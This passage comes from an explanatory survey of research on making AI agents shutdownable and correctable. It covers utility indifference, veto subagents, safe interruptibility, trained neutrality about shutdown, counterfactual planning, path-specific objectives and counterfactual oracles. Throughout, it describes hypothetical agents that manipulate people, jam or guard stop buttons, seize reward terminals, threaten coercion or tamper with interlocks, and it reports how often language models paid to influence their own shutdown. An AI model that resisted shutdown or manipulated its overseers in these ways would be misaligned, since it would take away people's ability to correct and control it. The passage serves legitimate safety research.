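Jessica Taylor examines the causal version in *Two Problems with Causal Counterfactual Utility Indifference* (2016). She imitates the interventions with a random event that the AI can't observe. With a tiny probability, one mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability, another pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI's score counts only the cases in which one of the mechanisms operates.

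The AI sees whether the button is down but not why, so it has to respond to an ordinary press as it would to a press by the hidden mechanism, by shutting down. Before it learns the state of the button, it gathers resources and postpones important decisions, because it doesn't yet know which goal it will serve.

In the cases that count, people's attempts to press the button have no effect on it. The selection model therefore effectively removes the causal arrow from people's intentions to the button, although that arrow exists in nearly every real case. Taylor found that removing it causes two kinds of bad behaviour.

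One problem is that the AI accepts bad bets. Suppose people try to press the button half the time, and someone offers the AI a bet that wins it 6 if the button's state doesn't match what they tried to do and loses it 5 if it does. In the cases the AI counts, the two match only half the time, so it expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. In reality they almost always match, so the AI loses 5 nearly every time.

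The other problem, for which Taylor credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that the AI tries to stop people from resisting it:

1. The AI cares about normal operation only in cases where the button stays up.
2. In some of those cases, people have tried to press it and failed.
3. They would then try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs, which would interfere with its work.
4. The AI therefore gains by making sure in advance that they won't, for example by manipulating them psychologically.

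Suppose normal operation is worth 100, people try to press the button half the time, and the bombs would destroy all of that value. Then E[U_N | do(no press)] is 50. Manipulation that prevents the bombing but reduces utility by 1 raises it to 99. The AI therefore manipulates people, even though they would hardly ever need the bombs if the button works. Designers could tell people not to resist if the button fails, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic. She suspected that a better form of indifference would avoid causal counterfactuals, but was unsure whether one exists.

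Taylor's AI at least can't tell a hidden mechanism from an ordinary button press. A commenter on *Stop Button: Towards a Causal Solution*, who was unsure whether he had understood the proposal, described what might happen if an AI could tell the difference. The AI in his example cares about what would happen if an intervention made people want to shut it down. When people see it preparing to kill everyone and want to shut it down, it locks the doors to the button, because their wish came from what they saw and not from an intervention.

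### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell also score actions under interventions on the button, but they divide the AI into two subagents instead of averaging two scores. One maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(press)], each given what the AI has observed. Both subagents must agree on every action, or the AI takes a default action.

Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to agree that the shutdown subagent will control the AI if somebody presses the button, and that the other subagent will control it if nobody does. Each accepts because it acts as if it is certain to get control. Until then, neither accepts an action that it considers worse than the default, so the shutdown subagent would normally veto a successor that pursued only U_N. Neither subagent should try to influence the button, because each acts as if nothing can influence it, but Wentworth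 and Lorell were least confident in this claim.

One commenter tested it with a lottery in which the AI might win control of the button. He supposed three equally likely cases:

- The principal presses the button, which is worth 0 to both subagents.
- The principal leaves it alone, which is also worth 0 to both.
- The AI wins control of the button, which is worth 6 to the normal-operation subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent.

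If the subagents condition on the button's state, both prefer a plan in which the AI leaves the button up after winning. The normal-operation subagent's average rises from 0 to 3 because the cases it averages over now include the win, and the shutdown subagent's average rises from −3 to 0 because the win drops out of its cases. Wentworth replied that the subagents intervene on the button instead of conditioning on it, so neither acts as if winning would give it any control, and the commenter accepted this.

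Other objections were harder to answer. The AI would still make the bad bets that Taylor described. Wentworth suggested adding a subagent with ordinary beliefs to trade against the other two, but didn't know whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button. Another commenter worried that subagents so mistaken about shutdown might also form false beliefs about other things, and that the shutdown subagent might veto any investment that paid off only later. Wentworth agreed with the first worry, but thought the second depended on U_S, which needn't value investments the same way as U_N.

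The default action also causes trouble. If it is to do nothing, which seems safest, a subagent whose goal is shutdown might accept it and veto everything else. The veto also doesn't protect the button. Wentworth confirmed that the shutdown subagent wouldn't object to removing the button, because that subagent acts as if the button will be pressed anyway. One commenter imagined the AI keeping the button in a vault full of sensors, where no human could reach it, to detect whether the button had become pressed on its own.

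If people can press the button at any time, Wentworth and Lorell propose using one subagent for each possible time of the first press. A commenter doubted that the method would extend to richer instructions, because every possible instruction would need a subagent with a veto. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the chance that none did would be about 0.004%.

### Learning as if never interrupted

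Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safe interruptibility concerns agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent could learn from each interruption to avoid the next one. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the work as a way to build agents that don't resist when people modify their actions, for example by shutting them down.

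Imagine a delivery robot that can take a corridor or go the long way round. If it reaches the end of the corridor it earns 10, and the long way earns 8. Half the time, the principal makes the robot stop in the corridor, where it earns nothing. What the robot learns depends on how it estimates the value of entering the corridor:

- SARSA, a standard learning rule, uses the next action that the robot actually takes, including a forced stop. The corridor is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to go the long way and avoid the principal.
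- Q-learning, another standard rule, uses the best next action available, whatever the robot actually does. The corridor is worth 10, so the robot keeps using it.
- A modified form of SARSA uses the action that the robot would have taken without the interruption. The corridor is again worth 10.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) lists Q-learning and a modified SARSA as safely interruptible. Under these rules, the robot obeys a forced stop but learns as if the stop had never happened, so the causal graph has no arrow from the principal's interruptions to the robot's estimates.

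*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) points out that the result requires a model whose states include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. Suppose the delivery robot's model has a "switched off" state in which no action earns any reward. If an interruption moves the robot into that state, its best next action is worth 0, so even Q-learning values the corridor at 5. If the model also includes the wire that carries the stop signal, the robot can learn that cutting the wire raises the corridor's value to 10. An AI that understands its surroundings well would probably represent both itself and its shutdown signals.

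### Knowing about shutdown without acting to change it

Elliott Thornley's approach, which he developed in 2024 and 2025, changes the agent's preferences and leaves its beliefs about shutdown accurate. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but not between ones of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. If such an agent knows exactly what each action will do, it first picks a trajectory length at random and then chooses the best trajectory of that length.

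When outcomes are uncertain, Thornley argues that these preferences, together with some further conditions, make the agent neutral. It never pays a cost merely to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Cullen and colleagues also describe a stronger condition, Neutrality+. If options X and Y leave the same shutdown times possible, the agent chooses X whenever:

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over every possible length l

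Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length l. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the sum, so the agent behaves roughly as if it couldn't change them.

In the earlier example, suppose the AI can jam the button so that it works only 1% of the time. Normal operation is the long trajectory and shutdown is the short one.

| Option | Value if no press | Value if press | Chance of a press | Plain agent | Compensated agent | Neutral agent |
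|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 1 | 50% | 50.5 | 100 | 101 |
| Jam the button | 99 | 0 | 1% | 98.0 | 99 | 99 |
| Prepare for shutdown | 99 | 50 | 50% | 74.5 | 99 | 149 |

The plain agent jams the button, and the compensated agent carries on as before. The neutral agent leaves the button alone and prepares for shutdown.

Because Neutrality+ conditions on trajectory length, it still permits some manipulation. The agent could build a device that triggers shutdown when its project goes badly and prevents it when the project goes well. The overall chance of shutdown stays at 50%, but a long trajectory now always contains a successful project. If the device costs 1, the sum is 149 + 0 = 149, compared with 101 for carrying on as before, so the agent builds it. *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* describes this kind of loophole, called trammelling, in which an agent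 that lacks some preferences makes no net shift between two groups of outcomes but manipulates the button to improve the outcomes within one group.

Hudson's own proposal scores an AI as if it could refuse changes to its goal without penalty. He objects that Thornley's agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Suppose an agent has received such a command and has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. It can either hand over its work, which adds 10 to the value of the short trajectory, or prepare to carry on, which adds 20 to the value of the long one. Under Neutrality+, the agent prepares to carry on, because the long trajectory doesn't get less weight for being unlikely.

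### Training for neutrality

To train this behaviour, Cullen and colleagues put an agent through the same task many times without letting it remember earlier rounds. In round i, the reward is:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here, c is the agent's score in that round, m is the best score possible for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer trajectories that offer more to collect.

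Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long trajectory in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, choosing the long trajectory again multiplies the reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while switching to the short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately, and it does best by choosing each length with probability 0.5.

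Cullen and colleagues first trained agents to collect coins in grids of up to five by five squares, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They used 976 grids for training and 200 for the final test. An agent's neutrality score was 1 if it split its choices evenly between two episode lengths and 0 if it always chose the same one. Its usefulness score was the share of the available coins, by value, that it collected given the length it had chosen.

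Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality and between 0.64 and 0.67 for usefulness. Agents with the new reward scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. The gain in usefulness was surprising because the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting.

The researchers also fine-tuned language models, but later found that the order of the answer options had partly driven the results. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new experiments with four larger models, randomised option order and short written reasoning before each answer. The training set had 2,048 questions. In most of them, the model had to choose between an earlier and a later shutdown, and between better and worse work at each.

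In a separate test, the models could influence when shutdown happened. In one question, a model writing a case brief had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. Spending time on a script would change the chances to 25% and 75%, but lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at both shutdown times, so a neutral agent declines it. A follow-up test used questions where the expected gain was small.

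| Model | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new reward | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary training | Paid to influence shutdown, new reward | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
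| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

All four models learned to randomise between shutdown times. This made them less willing to give something up for influence over shutdown, although the training had not directly targeted that willingness. On the main test, they still gave something up in at least about two-thirds of answers. The questions were also hypothetical, and the models had no real control over their shutdown.

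The new reward did more than make the models' choices more random. The models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work, and in no more than 8% when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each shutdown time. Raising the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature to 1.6, which made its answers more random, changed how often it influenced shutdown by at most about two percentage points. However, no temperature setting made its choices as random as training with the new reward did, so the comparison is incomplete.

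In a discussion of the results, a respondent conceded that the trained preferences alone don't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. But the respondent argued that exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and that people would probably notice attempts to create other kinds of agents because the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them.

### What neutrality costs, and whether agents need it

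Thorstad objects that the usefulness score hides a loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins before an early shutdown, or 1,000 if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent that chooses each option half the time collects 501 coins on average, while one that always presses the button collects 1,000. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because each collects all the coins available before whichever shutdown time it chooses. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he ends up in jail. The dodger ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

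Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They expect neutral agents to be useful in the real world, where outcomes are uncertain and neutrality doesn't require choosing a length at random. But in the case-brief question, neutrality still lowers the expected score by 0.4 points.

Thorstad thinks that whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. He thinks that Thornley's theorem about agents that prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button leaves out the effect of a request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that is asked to shut down may conclude that continuing would be dangerous, or may care about respecting the request itself.

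Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, and show that in some new situations most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that training does shape behaviour in new situations. For example, he says, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He adds that when a Google DeepMind team repeated the maths-problem experiment with three models and told them exactly how to allow the shutdown, the resistance disappeared.

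These points are reasons to expect less resistance from an AI that understands people's wishes and cares about them. Thornley's method is meant as a failsafe for an AI that doesn't. It is useful only if neutrality is easier to train reliably than good values, which Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested. Thornley expects it to be easier because neutrality is a fairly simple pattern and trainers can directly observe which trajectory length an agent has chosen.

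## Choosing actions in an altered model and taking them in the real world

Indifference methods correct an AI's reward so that the AI gains nothing by influencing the button. Holtman's counterfactual planning leaves the reward uncorrected and instead has the AI plan in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. It includes an explicit rule for applying the chosen policy in the real world.

### Two worlds and the rule that joins them

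In Holtman's terms, the selection model is the planning world and the deployment world is the learning world. At each step, the agent has the current state of its surroundings, s, and a record, o, of what it has observed and done so far. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A learning system turns the record into a prediction function L, which estimates what will follow from any state and action.
2. The agent's computing core builds a planning world that starts in the current state s, changes as L predicts and gives a reward R at each step.
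3. The core finds the policy π* with the highest expected total reward in that planning world.
4. The agent takes the action π*(s) in the learning world, adds the result to its record and starts again.

The agent definition is π(o, s) = π*(s), with L computed from o. If the planning world is the best forecast the agent can make, this is ordinary planning. A counterfactual planner follows the same steps with a planning world that differs from the forecast. In Holtman's simplest example, the planning world ends after N steps although the agent will run indefinitely, so the agent never starts a project whose rewards would come only after step N.

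For the stop-button agent, the learning world has an extra variable, the mode m, which is either "go" or "stop":

π(o, s, m) = π*(s) if m = go, and "do nothing" if m = stop

Pressing the button permanently switches the mode to "stop". Holtman adds two triggers that stop the agent automatically, one after a fixed running time and the other if its expected total reward in the planning world exceeds a set limit. He treats that total as a measure of the agent's power, and intends the limit to halt an agent that is becoming too powerful for people to supervise.

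In the planning world, the model the agent uses to choose its actions, the designers have removed the causal arrow from the stop button to the agent's later actions. Simulated people can still press the button, but this doesn't switch the simulated agent into a different mode, so it keeps working.

Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips at each of five steps. The principal has a 50% chance of pressing the button after the first step, and the agent can prevent this by guarding the button, which reduces its total by 2 paperclips.

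| First action | Total in an accurate planning world | Total in a planning world without the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 | 50 |
| Guard the button | 50 − 2 = 48 | 48 |

The agent guards the button if its planning world is accurate. If the planning world omits the mode, the agent leaves the button alone. If the principal then presses it, the real agent stops after making 10 paperclips.

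### Seizing the input terminal

A stop button allows only one correction. Holtman also designs an agent with an input terminal, through which people can replace its reward function while it runs. He splits the state of the world into the terminal's signal, I, and everything else, X. The signal at time t is a reward function, which determines the agent's reward at that time.

Suppose the terminal currently rewards paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or seize the terminal and enter a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every step. If the planning world is accurate, seizing the terminal gives no reward now and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step. Even with a 1% chance of winning a fight for the terminal, the expected reward would be 10⁹⁹⁹⁸, so the agent would start the fight.

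In the accurate planning world, an arrow runs from each signal, I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on, to the reward at the same step. Other arrows run from the signals to the agent's actions. Holtman makes two changes:

- He reroutes the arrows from the later signals to the rewards, so that they all start from I₀, the signal at the moment of planning.
- He deletes the arrows from the signals to the actions.

| First action | Reward now | Next reward, accurate planning world | Next reward, rerouted arrows |
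|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Seize the terminal | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | At most 10 |

The agent can still change the later signals in the altered planning world, but no reward depends on them, so seizing the terminal only loses it 10 paperclips. Whenever people upload a new function in the real world, it becomes I₀ in the next planning world, and the agent starts working towards it without ever having planned for the update.

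Holtman generalises this into a design method. An agent is indifferent to a variable if no chain of arrows runs from its decisions through that variable to a reward. Designers can therefore look for such chains in the planning world and delete or reroute arrows until none is left. Deleting every reward would also remove these chains, but the agent would have no reason to do anything useful.

Holtman's earlier designs produced the same behaviour with a compensation term. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can divert some production into lobbying people to press a "stop petrol cars" button earlier or later. As in the three-step shutdown problem, a reward fixed in advance had to have exactly the right value. The agent lobbied to delay the press when an electric car earned 1.5 afterwards, lobbied for an earlier press when the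 car earned 2.5, and did not lobby when it earned 2.

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) lets the agent calculate the compensation itself. Without the compensation, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it prevented the update altogether. With the compensation, it never lobbied, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people updated its reward function.

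Because the agent plans as if its reward function will never change, it also prepares badly for changes to it. In one simulation, just before the update, it stopped production to build extra petrol-car equipment, which it never used. In another, the electric-car equipment needed maintenance at the third step. The agent skipped it, made electric cars for three steps after the update and then could make nothing. Adding a penalty for neglected maintenance to the reward function solved this, but designers have to foresee what the agent will neglect. Holtman compares the agent to civil servants who keep awarding a grant they know is failing until the day a new policy takes effect.

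### Whether the policy fits the real world

Harms argued that a policy chosen in a model without the arrow from human values to the AI's action wouldn't fit a world that has that arrow. The agent definition removes this mismatch by specifying an action for every combination of real inputs. A real stop-button agent receives a record, a state and a mode. It passes the record to the learning system and the state to the planned policy, and the mode determines whether it acts on that policy.

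The definition also mostly solves the problem of unscored rows. Holtman's agent builds a new planning world at every step, starting from the state it is really in, so it has always just scored the action it is about to take. The designers of the kitchen with the blank camera, by contrast, chose its table only once. Anyone who knew all the parts of the definition and how the environment works could run it as a simulation to find out what will actually happen, which Harms worried we can't know. They would still have to judge whether the behaviour is safe, because the agent's scores describe a world that differs from the real one.

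To apply the definition to the pizza-and-cake kitchen, we treat the order slip as the input terminal. A slip that reads "pizza" gives the kitchen a reward for serving pizza, and the camera's picture is part of the state. If the diner's face shows a wish for cake, the kitchen can infer what the diner values, but it ignores this and serves pizza because cake earns no reward. It also gains nothing by swapping the slip for one that is easier to fulfil.

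But if the slip rewards pizzas eaten instead of pizzas served, the diner's tastes affect the reward again, so the kitchen has a reason to study the face of a diner who wants cake and work out how to make them eat pizza. Holtman's design removes the agent's interest in future signals from the terminal, but the agent can still use the side channel wherever people's reactions affect its reward.

### Whether a rational agent would remove its interlocks

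Holtman distinguishes a stop-button agent in the learning world from the simulated agent in its planning world. Only the simulated agent maximises R, and it has no interlocks to remove. The agent in the learning world carries out the agent definition. We can also describe it as maximising a reward that is 1 whenever it takes the action the definition prescribes and 0 otherwise. By that standard, it is perfectly rational to stop when the mode is "stop". One might object that a sufficiently intelligent stop-button agent will want to remove its interlocks because they stop it from maximising R, but Holtman replies that this confuses the two agents.

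This reward function proves little by itself, since Holtman acknowledges that one can make any behaviour rational in this way, which would include tearing out the interlocks. His reply about the effects of greater intelligence is more convincing. Better learning improves the prediction function L, and better planning brings the agent closer to the best policy in the planning world. Neither adds the missing mode to the planning world, so the agent doesn't acquire a direct incentive to protect itself from the button as it becomes more capable. The objection that greater intelligence would create this incentive therefore fails against a machine that actually implements the definition.

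A machine might only approximate the definition. Holtman notes that designers could in theory train a system with no explicit planning world by rewarding it for the actions the definition prescribes, though this might take impossibly long. The diagrams would then describe the training target, and we couldn't infer the system's incentives from them where training fell short.

The agent might also build a second machine to increase R in the planning world. Interlocks serve no purpose there, so the second machine probably wouldn't have any. Pressing the button would then stop the first machine but leave the second running. The limit on expected reward might stop the agent before it finished building the second machine, because the expected reward includes what both machines would achieve together. Holtman regards the general problem of stopping such machines as unsolved.

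### How the designs can fail

**Coercion.** The stop-button agent has no direct reason to block the button, but it may have an indirect one. An agent rewarded for paperclips could threaten to kill everyone who doesn't help to make them. If L predicts people's reactions accurately, the threat will work better in the planning world if the agent first blocks access to the button, because the simulated people don't know that their button is useless. Holtman therefore wants supervisors to watch for this move and press the button before it succeeds. If the agent predicts that they will always press it in time, it has no reason to try. If it predicts that it could succeed, its expected reward may exceed the limit, which would stop it before it acts. If the expected reward stays within the limit, the agent is unsafe.

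The input-terminal agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but not to the metal and electronics that produce it. It might take the terminal apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping plenty of scrap and spare parts closer to the factory. The designers have to set up this layout in the real world and rely on the learning system to represent it correctly in the planning world.

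The agent may also tamper with its own computing core. If it measures production with a paperclip sensor, it could gain by feeding false numbers into the core, and it might damage the interlock software in the process. Holtman suggests limiting the reward per step and surrounding the core with alarms. Let B be the largest total reward the limit allows, and suppose setting off an alarm carries a penalty of 200 × B. A tampering plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm then gains at most B and has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200 × B = 2B, so it isn't worth trying.

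If the learned model L is wrong, an action that looks harmless in the planning world may damage an interlock in the real one. An agent that sometimes acts at random to learn could also damage one by chance. Holtman thinks designers can reduce these risks but never prove them to be zero, so he recommends several independent safeguards.

The agent may also learn a model that ignores its choice of action. For instance, L could represent the agent's own hardware and predict the agent's movements from that. Such a model can fit every past observation, because the hardware did produce every past action. But the model then predicts the same future for every action, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. Holtman expects a preference for simpler models, together with some random actions, to prevent this in most cases.

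Counterfactual planning also gives the learning system a difficult task. The planning world has to represent what happens if people press the button and the agent carries on. The real agent always stops after a press, so its record contains no such case, and L has to extrapolate from other situations.

Holtman found another failure in the car factory example. He supposed that simulated people who update the reward function and still see petrol cars coming out will conclude that the system is faulty. Three steps later, they attack the factory and permanently disable the equipment for making petrol cars.

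The real agent obeys the update, so the attack never happens in the real world. But the compensated agent values the update by simulating a future in which it keeps making petrol cars and the attack does happen. Delaying the update also delays the simulated attack, which can make lobbying worthwhile in the real world. In the bombing example that Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, an AI likewise manipulates real people to prevent resistance that would occur only if the button had failed.

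Holtman tested eleven levels of lobbying power, the number of steps by which one round of lobbying delays a decision. The agent lobbied in the real world at five of them, from 0.4 to 0.8. At the other levels, it either did not lobby or lobbied only in its simulated future, after the update. By that point the real agent had switched to electric cars, so it had no petrol production to defend. Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears as the agent becomes more powerful, but this result comes from one simple world with one kind of attack.

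In a later version of his 2019 paper, Holtman points out that an agent can provably satisfy all the requirements Soares and colleagues set for its utility function and still be less corrigible than people would like. The requirements concern the agent's incentives towards the button, but this agent lobbies because of what it expects people to do when the button doesn't work.

This also complicates attempts to make the planning world safer by editing it. Giving the simulated people powerful weapons would make most agents less willing to start a fight, but Holtman warns that it could make the input-terminal agent more dangerous, since its simulated people are already inclined to attack.

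### Scoring only the effects that bypass a protected variable

Holtman's recipe works best for things designers can easily identify, such as a terminal's signal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies a similar idea to parts of the world such as people's preferences and political beliefs. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for and easy to harm on purpose. For example, designers may have no ethical way to rank political beliefs but may still want to stop a recommender system from manipulating those beliefs.

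An agent can gain by influencing people's beliefs or tastes even when its reward leaves them out. For example, if users with predictable tastes click more, a recommender rewarded for clicks gains by making their tastes predictable. Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains it in terms of whether the agent would care how it influenced a variable if it could choose that influence separately from its other effects. The paper also connects the incentive with intention, since an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

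A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate variable. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z the delicate variable. The score is:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Z_ā is the course that Z would have taken under the default action. The agent therefore scores each action as if it had its usual effects on everything except Z. The procedure has five steps:

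1. Divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S.
2. Draw the causal diagram and cut the arrows into later values of Z from the agent's actions and from S.
3. Choose a default and estimate how Z would develop under it.
4. For each action, simulate the results with Z following that estimate, assuming the agent will continue with its current policy afterwards.
5. Choose or train the agent by the resulting scores.

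The estimate in the third step must not depend on the action being considered, or the incentive returns. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted default policy. If that is too hard, designers can use a rule for how Z normally changes or hold Z at its present value.

In his comment on *counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman compares his input-terminal agent with an earlier recommender design of this kind. Both calculate future rewards from a variable that represents the past. His agent uses the terminal's current signal, and the recommender uses a model of the user's original opinions.

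Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still there, even if it has pushed them in. Pushing them in therefore doesn't raise its score, so it takes the long way.

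If the person falls in for some other reason, the same agent takes the short way. It observes the real state of the delicate variable and plans from there, so its policy receives the same kinds of input in scoring and in deployment. In another version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushes the person in by accident, then uses the open path. This agent earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 with a penalty of 11 for each push, which represents what the designers care about. An agent that pushes the person in on purpose scores −1 with the same penalty.

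### When the policy changes the variable anyway

Cutting an arrow in the scoring model doesn't stop the agent from influencing the variable. For example, a recommender might show a user one article a day for two days, each about either sport or gossip. The following numbers are not from Farquhar and colleagues. The path-specific recommender chooses using a model in which the user's tastes don't change. Each total assumes the recommender makes its best choice on the second day.

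| How the user responds | First article | Expected clicks with tastes held fixed | Real expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks sport 60%, gossip 50%; seeing gossip raises gossip to 90% | Sport | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| | Gossip | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Clicks sport 50%, gossip 60%; seeing gossip raises gossip to 90% | Sport | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | Gossip | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Clicks sport 60%, gossip 50%; seeing sport lowers both to 10% | Sport | 1.2 | 0.7 |
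| | Gossip | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An ordinary recommender follows the last column and shows gossip first in all three cases. In the first case, it does so only to change the user's tastes, and the path-specific objective prevents this. In the second, gossip is already the better choice, so the path-specific recommender also shows it first, and the user's tastes change just as much. In the third, the path-specific recommender drives the user away because it doesn't count the damage.

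*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) names these effects separately. An agent has an instrumental control incentive if it gains utility by influencing a variable. An impact incentive also covers influence that is only a side effect. Path-specific objectives remove only the instrumental control incentive. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) discusses a recommender that gains by influencing its users' opinions. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman with identifying a related problem. If a delicate variable carries information about the agent's utility, the agent may influence it systematically even without an incentive to do so. For example, the articles that interest a user most may also be the ones that radicalise them.

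The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a computer system that makes users type out a command before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions, but they consider stability hard to prove.

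Their own experiment shows what happens without it. They simulated recommenders serving ten types of user and ten types of article, in an environment where users always became more interested in whatever they saw. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The drift didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some, and accurate ones caused more because users saw the same topics more often.

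Harms's similarity term penalises unintended drift, but it also gives the AI a reason to reproduce whatever changes would have happened without it. A path-specific objective doesn't give the AI that reason, because its score never depends on what really happens to the delicate variable.

An agent has no incentive to protect a variable if it chooses actions in a model where they cannot affect that variable. Suppose designers treat the principal's judgement about whether to press the shutdown button as delicate, and so remove the agent's influence on it from the model. The agent then gains nothing by deceiving the principal or by correcting a misunderstanding, even one that its own reports caused. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to help keep its safeguards working, and designers would have to reward that separately.

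The method also requires knowledge that designers may not have: a causal diagram, a way to observe things like beliefs, and a moral judgement about what counts as delicate. Experiments can't measure the path-specific effects beyond a single step, because nobody can observe a world in which the agent's action affects S while Z develops as if the agent had acted differently. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulator or estimate them with further assumptions, but the agent's behaviour then depends on how well the simulator or assumptions match the people it will deal with.

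## Making the assumed situation occur some of the time

Path-specific objectives score an agent in a situation that nobody can observe, so designers have to rely on a simulator or on assumptions. But designers can make some of these situations actually occur. If they do this occasionally and at random, they can score the AI on those occasions and let it work normally otherwise. The selection model then describes a small, real part of the deployment world.

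### An oracle scored only on answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. In the worst case they assume, at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and being released would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then choose that answer.

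Their alternative, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability, the system erases the answer before anyone sees it.
4. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.
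5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic grader waits for the real value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure (E) happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle gets the highest expected score by giving the true average of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. Since the reward is 0 without an erasure, the oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the average of F when nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from an answer that would persuade people to release it, because its episode ends before anyone can read that answer.

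The selection model has no arrow from the answer to the world, and in erased episodes the real world has none either. Because chance alone determines which answers the system erases, conditioning on an erasure gives the same result as intervening to hide the answer. Armstrong (2019) adds in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the design also works with a system that only predicts a sequence, so it does not need a reward function.

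### What the forecast is true of

The following example is not from Armstrong and O'Rourke. Suppose a share will cost 100 if nobody reads the forecast, and 60 plus half the forecast price if people do. Suppose also that the oracle erases 1% of its forecasts.

| Forecast | Price if nobody reads it | Squared error | Price if people read it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 100 |
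| 110 | 100 | 100 | 115 | 25 |
| 120 | 100 | 400 | 120 | 0 |

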